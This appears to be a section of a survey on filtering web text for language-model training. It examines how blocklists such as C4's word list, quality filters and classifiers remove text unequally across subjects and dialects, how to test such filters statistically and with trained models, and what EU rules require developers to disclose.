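Some of these deletions are justified. Lucy and colleagues found many lists of product names and specifications, which would teach a model little, among pages from the subjects most often removed. They also tested each filter separately, while developers usually apply several in a row. Still, the results show that replacing a word list with a quality filter changes whose text is removed. Gopher's rules removed legal pages least often, although C4's word list often deleted them, and removed fashion pages most often, although these seldom contain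 a listed word.

#### Attempts to correct the filters

Some developers have adjusted their quality filters in response to such mistakes. *CuraWeb* (2026) drops several of Gopher's rules because they removed too much good text, and relaxes others. One rule deletes pages when letters make up too little of the text, and *CuraWeb* lowers its cutoff from 80% to 26% to save scientific pages full of formulas. It also uses a language model to sort pages by subject, with separate categories for "Adult" and "Health".

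AllenAI also sorts by subject. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes dividing web text into 24 topics, including "Adult Content", and each topic into 20 levels of quality. The system therefore compares a page about jewelry with other pages on similar subjects, not with news reports. The builders can choose how much to take from each of the 480 groups. This could protect sexual-health pages too, if the topic classifier reliably distinguishes them from pornography.

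A quality filter may also look better than it is. Developers often choose filters by training models on the filtered text and comparing their test scores. *Gaperon* (2025) found that some filters are especially likely to keep web pages containing questions from those tests. Keeping only the top 5% of pages ranked by one popular filter makes a leaked question about 20 times as common in the training text. A model trained on that text may then score higher because it has seen the answers.

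### Filters for images and captions

Filters that don't target offensive words can produce a similar pattern. *Who's in and who's out?* (Hong, Kohno and colleagues, 2024) examines a filter for pairs of images and captions from the web. A model called CLIP rates how well each caption matches its image, and the filter keeps the 30% of pairs with the highest ratings.

Using the same search patterns as Dodge and colleagues, they found that the filter removed captions with words such as "lesbian" and "transgender" more often than captions mentioning other identities. It also widened the gap between men and women in images with one face, where software labeled 42% more faces as male than as female before filtering and 64% more afterward. The labels are unreliable for individuals, and the filter may partly be reacting to websites with poor captions. Even so, a filter designed without a list of offensive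 words may still treat groups unequally.

### Letting a classifier overrule the list

In two-stage filtering, a word list no longer decides which pages to delete. It only selects pages for a classifier to judge. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, used this design to remove text that could help someone make a biological weapon:

1. A language model extracted technical terms from 15,231 scientific papers on dangerous topics. The team dropped terms that were also common in ordinary biology papers, which left 6,178.
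2. A program searched every page for these terms. It kept any page with fewer than two, without further checks.
3. A classifier read the remaining pages and estimated the probability that each one contained dangerous knowledge. The program deleted those above a threshold.

About 92% of pages in the main training text passed the list, so the classifier had to process only one page in twelve. Building and running the whole filter took less than 1% of the computing power used to train the model.

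In text for the final stage of training, the list alone would have removed 9.36% of documents. Adding the classifier cut this to 4.96% when it was set to delete a page at even a very low score, and to 2.02% at a more ordinary threshold of 50%. At the 50% threshold, the classifier kept almost four in five of the documents that the list had selected.

On test data, the list found 98% of the dangerous documents, but only 44% to 58% of the documents it selected were dangerous. That share was probably far lower on web pages, because dangerous documents are much rarer there than in the test data, where they made up about a third. Of all pages in the main training text, the list selected 8.42%, and the classifier at the 50% threshold confirmed only 0.94% as dangerous. If the classifier was right, about 11% of the pages the list selected were dangerous. Such a list would remove many harmless pages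 if it were the only filter, but it works well for choosing pages to review.

If C4's list were used in this way, the classifier would check only pages that the list flags, so the filter would still miss hateful text that contains no listed words. The classifier might also restore a smaller share of pages labeled AAE than of White-aligned pages. Suppose a biased toxicity classifier confirmed 80% of the list's deletions of AAE pages and 40% of its deletions of White-aligned pages. The removal rate would fall from 42% to 34% for AAE pages and from 6.2% to 2.5% for White-aligned pages. Both groups would lose less text, but AAE pages would be about 14 times as likely to be removed as White-aligned pages, up from seven.

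The order of the filters also matters. InternLM2's pipeline filtered text first with a word list and then with two classifiers. If the first round deleted the pages with listed words, the classifiers could not restore those removed by mistake.

### Advantages of a word list

A word list still has practical advantages. It takes less computing power than a classifier, because searching for fixed words needs only ordinary processors, while a classifier has to run a model on every page. Without a word list, a small team with billions of pages might not be able to filter them at all.

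A list is also easy to publish, and its results are easy to reproduce. Anyone can read all 403 entries of Shutterstock's English list, run C4's rule again and get the same result. A classifier such as Perspective runs as an online service, which its owner can change or withdraw. Even when developers release a classifier, people can learn little from its parameters about whom it will affect. Gururangan and colleagues had to assemble a new collection of school newspapers to learn what kinds of writing GPT-3's filter rated highly.

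Mistakes in a list are also easy to correct. A builder can count how many pages each word removes, read a sample and drop the words that remove the most good pages. O'Brien and colleagues automated part of this by keeping only terms for which at least 40% of occurrences were in dangerous papers. A similar test with pornographic and ordinary pages might well have taken "sex" off C4's list. Correcting a classifier's bias against a dialect usually requires new labels from people who know the dialect, then retraining and rechecking the classifier.

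## How can a filter be tested before it is used?

The easiest way to test a word list is to read a random sample of the pages it would delete. A few hundred pages are enough to estimate how many of the deletions are mistakes. Comparing removal rates across groups of pages takes more work, and training models with and without the filter takes far more computing power. All of these tests depend on someone's judgment of which pages are offensive, and careful readers often disagree.

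Every test is easier if the builder first runs the filter in a mode that marks pages instead of deleting them.

### Reading a sample of the removed pages

Suppose readers find 18 inoffensive pages in a random sample of 50 removed pages, or 36%, as in the hand check of C4 pages mentioning "gay". Another sample of 50 would probably give a different figure. A 95% confidence interval expresses this uncertainty. It is a range calculated by a method that captures the true share in about 95% of samples. One good method is the Wilson interval, which *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* also uses. If *p* is the share found in the sample, *n* is the number of pages and *z* is 1.96, the interval is

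[ *p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* √( *p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*² ) ] / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

Readers found 18 inoffensive pages in a sample of 50 that the filter had removed, which gives a 95% confidence interval of 24% to 50% for the share removed by mistake. The filter's precision on these pages could therefore be anywhere from 50% to 76%. For pages mentioning "lesbian", readers found 11 inoffensive pages in 50, and the interval is 13% to 35%. Samples of this size can't show which of the two groups had the higher rate of mistakes.

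In larger samples, the margin of error is close to 1.96 × √( *p*(1 − *p*)/*n* ). For a margin of five percentage points and a share near 36%, the builder needs

*n* = 1.96² × 0.36 × 0.64 / 0.05² ≈ 355 pages

A builder who can't estimate the share should assume 50%, which requires the largest sample, 385 pages. Halving the margin of error takes four times as many pages. The size of the corpus hardly matters, so 385 pages are enough whether the filter removes 30 million pages or 3 billion. But a builder who wants the same margin for medical pages alone needs 385 medical pages.

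These formulas assume that the pages are independent of one another, so the builder should remove near-duplicates before sampling. Sentences from the same page raise a similar problem. When the 2026 audit measured how far the filters agreed, it therefore redrew its sample 1,000 times, taking whole documents each time, and used the spread of the results as the margin of error.

#### Why recall needs a sample of the kept pages

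Removed pages can't show how much offensive text the filter missed. Suppose a list removes 70,000 of a million pages, and a sample shows that 60% of these, or 42,000, deserved deletion. The builder then reads 1,000 of the 930,000 kept pages and finds 10 that the list should have removed. That is 1%, or about 9,300 pages in all, so recall is

42,000 / (42,000 + 9,300) ≈ 82%

This estimate is rough even though the sample of kept pages is large. The interval for 10 pages in 1,000 runs from 0.5% to 1.8%, so recall could be anywhere from 71% to 89%. Readers here go through about a hundred harmless kept pages for each offensive one they find. A toxicity classifier could pick out suspicious pages for them to read first, but it misses some offensive pages too, so they would still need to read a random sample of the rest.

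### Comparing removal rates across groups

A filter with good precision overall may still make most of its mistakes on one subject or dialect. The usual measure is a rate ratio, the removal rate for one group divided by the rate for a reference group. C4's filter removed 42% of pages labeled African American English (AAE) and 6.2% of pages labeled White-aligned, a ratio of 6.8.

The ratio between two groups' removal rates doesn't show how much text either group loses. If a filter removes 0.02% of one group's pages and 0.01% of another's, the ratio is 2, but both groups keep nearly everything. The difference between the two rates, which is 36 percentage points for C4, is therefore worth reporting too.

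#### The choice of denominator

The ratio also depends on which pages the builder counts. In this invented example, a filter treats harmless pages the same way in both groups, but one group has far more pornography.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Pornographic pages | 300 | 20 |
| Pornographic pages removed | 285 | 19 |
| Harmless pages | 700 | 980 |
| Harmless pages removed | 35 | 49 |
| Removal rate, all pages | 32% | 6.8% |
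| Removal rate, harmless pages | 5% | 5% |

The ratio is 4.7 across all pages and 1 across harmless pages alone. The second figure is the better measure of unfair mistakes, but it takes more work because someone has to label samples of both removed and kept pages in each group.

The worst way to test a filter is to count only text that some filter has already flagged, as the 2026 audit appears to have done. The audit also collected 257,210 unflagged sentences from the same documents, but used them only to study the guardrails.

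Testing many groups also risks false alarms. With 20 groups and the usual 5% standard of significance, about one group will appear to differ by chance even if the filter treats them all alike. The audit used the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure to limit these errors. It ranks the *m* results from the smallest *p*-value (the probability of a difference at least that large arising by chance) to the largest, and finds the last one whose *p*-value is at most 0.05 × rank/*m*. That result and all those ranked before it count as significant. On average, no more than about 5% of the differences reported this way should be false.

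#### Errors in the group labels

Programs usually assign the group labels, and their errors can raise or lower the ratio. Suppose 1,000 of a million pages are in a certain dialect, and the filter removes 40% of them and 6% of the rest, a true ratio of 6.7. A program correctly labels 800 of the 1,000 dialect pages but also labels 0.1% of the other pages as dialect. That adds 999 wrong pages, and because the dialect is rare, they make up more than half of the pages with the label.

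If the mislabeled pages are ordinary, the filter removes 6% of them, so the measured removal rate for the dialect drops to 21% and the ratio to 3.5. But if the program mislabels pages because they contain blocklisted words, the filter removes all 999, so the measured rate rises to 73% and the ratio to about 12.

People who know the dialect can check the labels on a sample of the labeled pages that were removed and a sample of those that were kept. If the labels are wrong more often among the removed pages, the measured removal rate is too high.

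### Training small models with and without the filter

The most careful published tests of C4's rules come from the Hugging Face team that built FineWeb. In *The FineWeb Datasets*, Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024) describe training two models, each with 1.71 billion parameters, on each version of their data. To test a filter, they trained each model on about 28 billion tokens. The two models had different random starting weights and different random samples of the text, so averaging their scores reduced the effect of chance.

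One such run takes roughly 200 hours on a single H100, a high-end AI chip, assuming the usual six operations per parameter per token and typical efficiency. The whole project trained more than 70 models, some in longer runs, and took about 80,000 chip-hours.

The team scored the models on eight sets of multiple-choice questions, mostly about common sense, school science and academic subjects. They tested C4's rules on the April 2019 crawl that Google had used to build C4, and compared scores on HellaSwag, a test in which the model picks the most plausible continuation of a passage.

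| C4 rule | Tokens removed | Result on HellaSwag | Used in FineWeb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines must end in punctuation | About 30% | Largest gain from a single rule | No |
| No curly brackets | 2.8% | Small gain | Yes |
| Word lengths | 4.3% | Small gain | Yes |
| No "lorem ipsum", "Javascript" or policy notices | Under 0.5% each | Not tested separately | Yes |
| LDNOOBW word list | Not reported | Not reported | No |

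All the tested rules together matched C4's score. The team still dropped the punctuation rule because it deleted so much text. The other rules combined scored higher than the punctuation rule alone and removed only about 7% of tokens.

Penedo and colleagues mention the word list when they describe C4, but report no test of it. For FineWeb they used a list of adult websites instead, so Mendu and colleagues were probably wrong to say that FineWeb used the word list. The FineWeb tests suggest that the list wasn't needed for good scores on HellaSwag, since the other rules matched C4's score without it.

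The team also tested a cleaning step by training a model on the text that step had removed. Deleting duplicates across all 96 crawls at once had left only a tenth of one crawl from 2013. The team trained one model on that tenth and another on the removed text, after deleting the duplicates within it. The second model did better. The researchers then looked at the surviving pages and found more advertisements and lists of keywords. They had assumed that removing more duplicates would always help, and would not have discovered the mistake if they hadn't kept the removed text.

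#### What average scores miss

Suppose 1% of the test questions are about sexual health, and filtering cuts a model's accuracy on them from 60% to 30%. Its accuracy on the whole test falls by only 0.3 percentage points.

In FineWeb's tests of 16 other rules, the average scores were all between 42.0% and 42.9%, although the rules removed anywhere from 0.8% to 57% of tokens. The average was 42.58% for the rule that removed 57% and 42.59% for one that removed 3.4%. Each model trained on the same number of tokens however much text the filter had removed, so the scores reflect the mix of text rather than the amount left. They are also weak evidence of how a filter affects subjects that the questions don't cover.

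Benchmark scores can rise while a model gets worse at a particular kind of text. FineWeb-Edu, which keeps only FineWeb's educational pages, raised accuracy on ARC, a set of school science questions, from 46% to 57%. Penedo and colleagues also measured perplexity, where lower is better, on text from many sources.

| Text | Trained on FineWeb | Trained on FineWeb-Edu |
|---|---|---|
| Tweets in AAE | 246.9 | 575.1 |
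| White-aligned tweets | 98.5 | 192.4 |
| Wikipedia on public health | 12.8 | 11.8 |
| Wikipedia on human medicine | 12.0 | 13.4 |

The education filter multiplied perplexity by 2.3 on AAE tweets and by 2.0 on White-aligned ones. Most of the increase probably reflects a general shortage of casual writing, but the increase was still larger for AAE. Neither increase can be detected from the scores for science questions.

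A test of a word list should compare models trained with and without the filter, measuring their perplexity separately on ordinary text and on each kind of harmless text that the list might remove. The builder has to keep the test pages out of every model's training data. Otherwise, the model trained without the filter will have an unfair advantage because it has already seen them. Separate sets of questions, written by people who know the subject, can show whether a change in perplexity matters in practice.

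The builder also needs to train a model after deleting as much text at random as the filter removed. If this model does as badly as the one trained on filtered text, the loss came from having less text, not from which pages the filter removed.

Tests on small models have limits. Penedo and colleagues chose questions on which models of this size already scored above chance, which rules out many difficult subjects. They acknowledge that tests at a more realistic scale might be more reliable, and that they didn't test models after instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow requests. The experiments by Longpre and colleagues, which used 1.5-billion-parameter models, are also limited by model size.

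### Asking affected people and subject experts

Whichever test is used, people must still decide which pages the filter should remove. A sexual-health nurse is more likely than a programmer to notice that a blunt page on contraception is accurate and useful. In the 2026 audit, the Dolma filter flagged a sentence explaining that a doctor may scrape away a little rough skin to examine a wart. One reader wanted to keep the sentence because people with warts might need the information.

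Even well-informed readers disagree. The audit's two readers gave the same answer for 85% of their 500 sentences, which sounds high. But they wanted to keep most sentences, so they would often have agreed by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The audit reports a kappa of 0.46, which implies that the readers would have agreed about 72% of the time by chance. Their actual agreement was slightly less than halfway between that level and perfect agreement.

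A larger sample doesn't reduce the uncertainty that comes from readers disagreeing. Suppose two people read thousands of removed pages. They agree that 55% are offensive and 30% are harmless, and disagree about the remaining 15%. The filter's precision is 55% if both readers must call a page offensive for it to count, and 70% if one is enough. Reading more pages would narrow the margin of error around each figure, but the 15-point gap would remain. Reporting both figures is more honest than having a third person break the ties.

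Asking readers more specific questions can reduce disagreement about which pages to remove. In the AAE study, speakers of the dialect agreed well on whether a page contained AAE, but hardly at all on whether it was inappropriate. Someone building a filter could ask separately whether a page is sexually explicit, whether it insults anyone, and whether a reader would lose something useful if it were removed. Readers may agree on the first two answers even if they disagree about removing the page.

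Readers may also disagree because they weigh the same facts differently. The audit's readers recommended keeping an advertisement for call girls so that sex workers would stay visible, but marked 41 sentences for removal because the text treated sex workers as commodities. Including more sex workers among the readers might not produce agreement, but it would show the builder what the people most affected thought. The audit recommends consulting affected groups about how a corpus represents them, then checking whether the filters flag text that those groups consider fair.

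### Keeping a record that others can check

Publishing the removed pages lets other people repeat all these tests, which is what made C4 so useful for research. But those pages would include pornography and possibly illegal material, so few builders will want to host them. For text from Common Crawl, builders can instead publish each page's identifier and why the filter removed it, and researchers can retrieve the pages themselves.

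The log should record every listed word found on a removed page. C4's program stopped at the first match, so a log of its decisions wouldn't show which pages would survive if "sex" were taken off the list. With a full log, a builder can count the pages that each entry removes by itself. The 2026 audit also recommends that builders publish how often a list flags text about different groups.

FineWeb's documentation lists fields for the address, date, language score and Common Crawl location of each page it kept, but none for removed pages or the rule that removed them. The team published its code, so a researcher could find out what was removed by running the pipeline again, at considerable expense.

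RedPajama-V2 avoids much of this work by attaching filter scores to pages as labels, so each user can decide which pages to drop. According to *RedPajama* (2024), the labels describe features such as a page's length, repetitiveness and similarity to Wikipedia, and include a measure based on the LDNOOBW list. *Suri* (2024), on training models to follow detailed writing instructions, and *LiLiuM* (2024), on eBay's language models, both report using the LDNOOBW label, among others, to filter the corpus.

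Labels let a user try a different threshold, or ignore the word list, without processing the web text again, but they don't ensure that anyone checks the results. *Suri* and *LiLiuM* used the same thresholds for several measures of repeated text, which suggests that users often copy them from earlier projects.

#### What the European Union requires

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. They must complete the form in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). One section is for a general description of measures to keep illegal content out of the training data, such as "blacklists, keywords, and model-based classifiers".

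These questions reveal little about a filter like C4's. They cover only content that is illegal under EU law, and most of what C4's list removed was legal. The section also excludes data selection meant to make a model more capable, which is close to the reason Google's researchers gave for using the list. A developer doesn't have to publish the words on a list, the amount of text it removed, or any estimate of its mistakes, but can add other information about data processing in an optional box.

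The Commission says this is partly to protect trade secrets, including exactly how developers curate their data. But it also says in the same document that the summaries may help companies that build on a model judge how diverse its training data is. Removal rates by subject or dialect would help them do that better than a statement that the developer used keywords.

According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the duty to publish a summary of training content applies to new models from August 2, 2025, and to older ones from August 2, 2027. The Commission has been able to enforce it since August 2, 2026. In January 2026, *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) found only four published summaries and one similar document from Microsoft. By the start of enforcement, the AI Accountability Lab had assessed 39 summaries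 in *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*. It reports that xAI's summary for Grok describes no relevant measures in the section on removing illegal content.

Blankvoort and colleagues grade the summaries on 242 points, 17 of them about data processing. Two of the five documents got full marks for that section. Since the grading follows the Commission's form, a developer can get full marks without revealing what its filters removed by mistake.

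### A test plan for one word list

Suppose a builder has 200 million English pages and a blocklist of 300 words. The builder wants to remove pornography but keep medical, legal and educational pages, even those with explicit vocabulary. Before looking at any results, the builder decides that the list may remove at most 5% of the harmless pages on any subject. The numbers in this example are invented.

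The builder first runs the blocklist without deleting anything and records every match. The list matches 12 million pages, or 6%. On 4 million of them, "sex" is the only listed word.

To test the filter, three readers, one of them a sexual-health nurse, label 400 pages chosen at random from those it marked for removal. They judge 220 to be pornographic, so the filter's precision is 55%, give or take five percentage points. They then read 100 pages for each of the ten blocklist entries that are most often the only reason a page is marked. Of the 100 pages marked only for "sex", 15 are pornographic.

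In the third step, the readers check a random sample of 2,000 unmarked pages, which the filter would keep, and find that 10 (0.5%) are pornographic. This implies about 940,000 such pages in the corpus, with an interval from roughly 500,000 to 1.7 million. The builder can now estimate the effect of removing "sex" from the list.

| | Full list | Without "sex" |
|---|---|---|
| Pages removed | 12 million | 8 million |
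| Pornographic pages removed | 6.6 million | 6.0 million |
| Harmless pages removed | 5.4 million | 2.0 million |
| Precision | 55% | 75% |
| Recall | 88% | 80% |

Taking one word off the list would save 3.4 million harmless pages and let in 600,000 pornographic ones. The builder accepts the trade.

**4. Test pages known to be harmless.** The nurse collects 1,000 pages from clinics, health agencies and rape crisis centers. The shortened list still removes 30% of them, compared with 2% of pages on other health subjects. Because 30% is far above the 5% limit, the builder has a classifier review any page whose only matches are clinical words, and the removal rate falls to 4%.

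AAE speakers also choose 500 harmless AAE pages, and the builder matches them with 500 harmless pages of similar length in mainstream English. The filter removes 60 of the AAE pages and 25 of the others, a ratio of 2.4 (95% interval 1.5 to 3.8). The AAE rate of 12% is also above the limit. The builder finds in the log that two entries cause most of the difference. After reading the affected pages with the speakers, the builder also sends pages that match only those two entries to the classifier, and the AAE rate drops to 5%.

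**5. The readers label new pages.** The builder changed the filter to fix mistakes in the first samples, so testing it on those samples again would make it look better than it is. The readers label another 400 removed pages, and the builder repeats step 4 with newly collected health and AAE pages. Not counting the health and AAE pages, each reader has now labeled 3,800 pages, which takes about 63 hours at a minute per page.

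The builder can train six small models: two on the unfiltered corpus, two on the filtered corpus, and two on a corpus with the same amount of text deleted at random. At FineWeb's scale, this takes about 1,200 chip-hours. The builder then compares the models' perplexity on sexual-health pages, conversations in African American English, and ordinary pages, all kept out of training. If the filtered models do clearly worse than the random-deletion models on one of these kinds of text, the builder looks for the missing pages in the log and restores some of them before training the full-sized model.

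**7. Publish the results.** The builder releases the list, the code, the number of pages each entry removed, and each reader's labels. The builder also releases the Common Crawl identifiers of the removed pages, so that a clinic or researcher can look up a page and see which word caused its removal.
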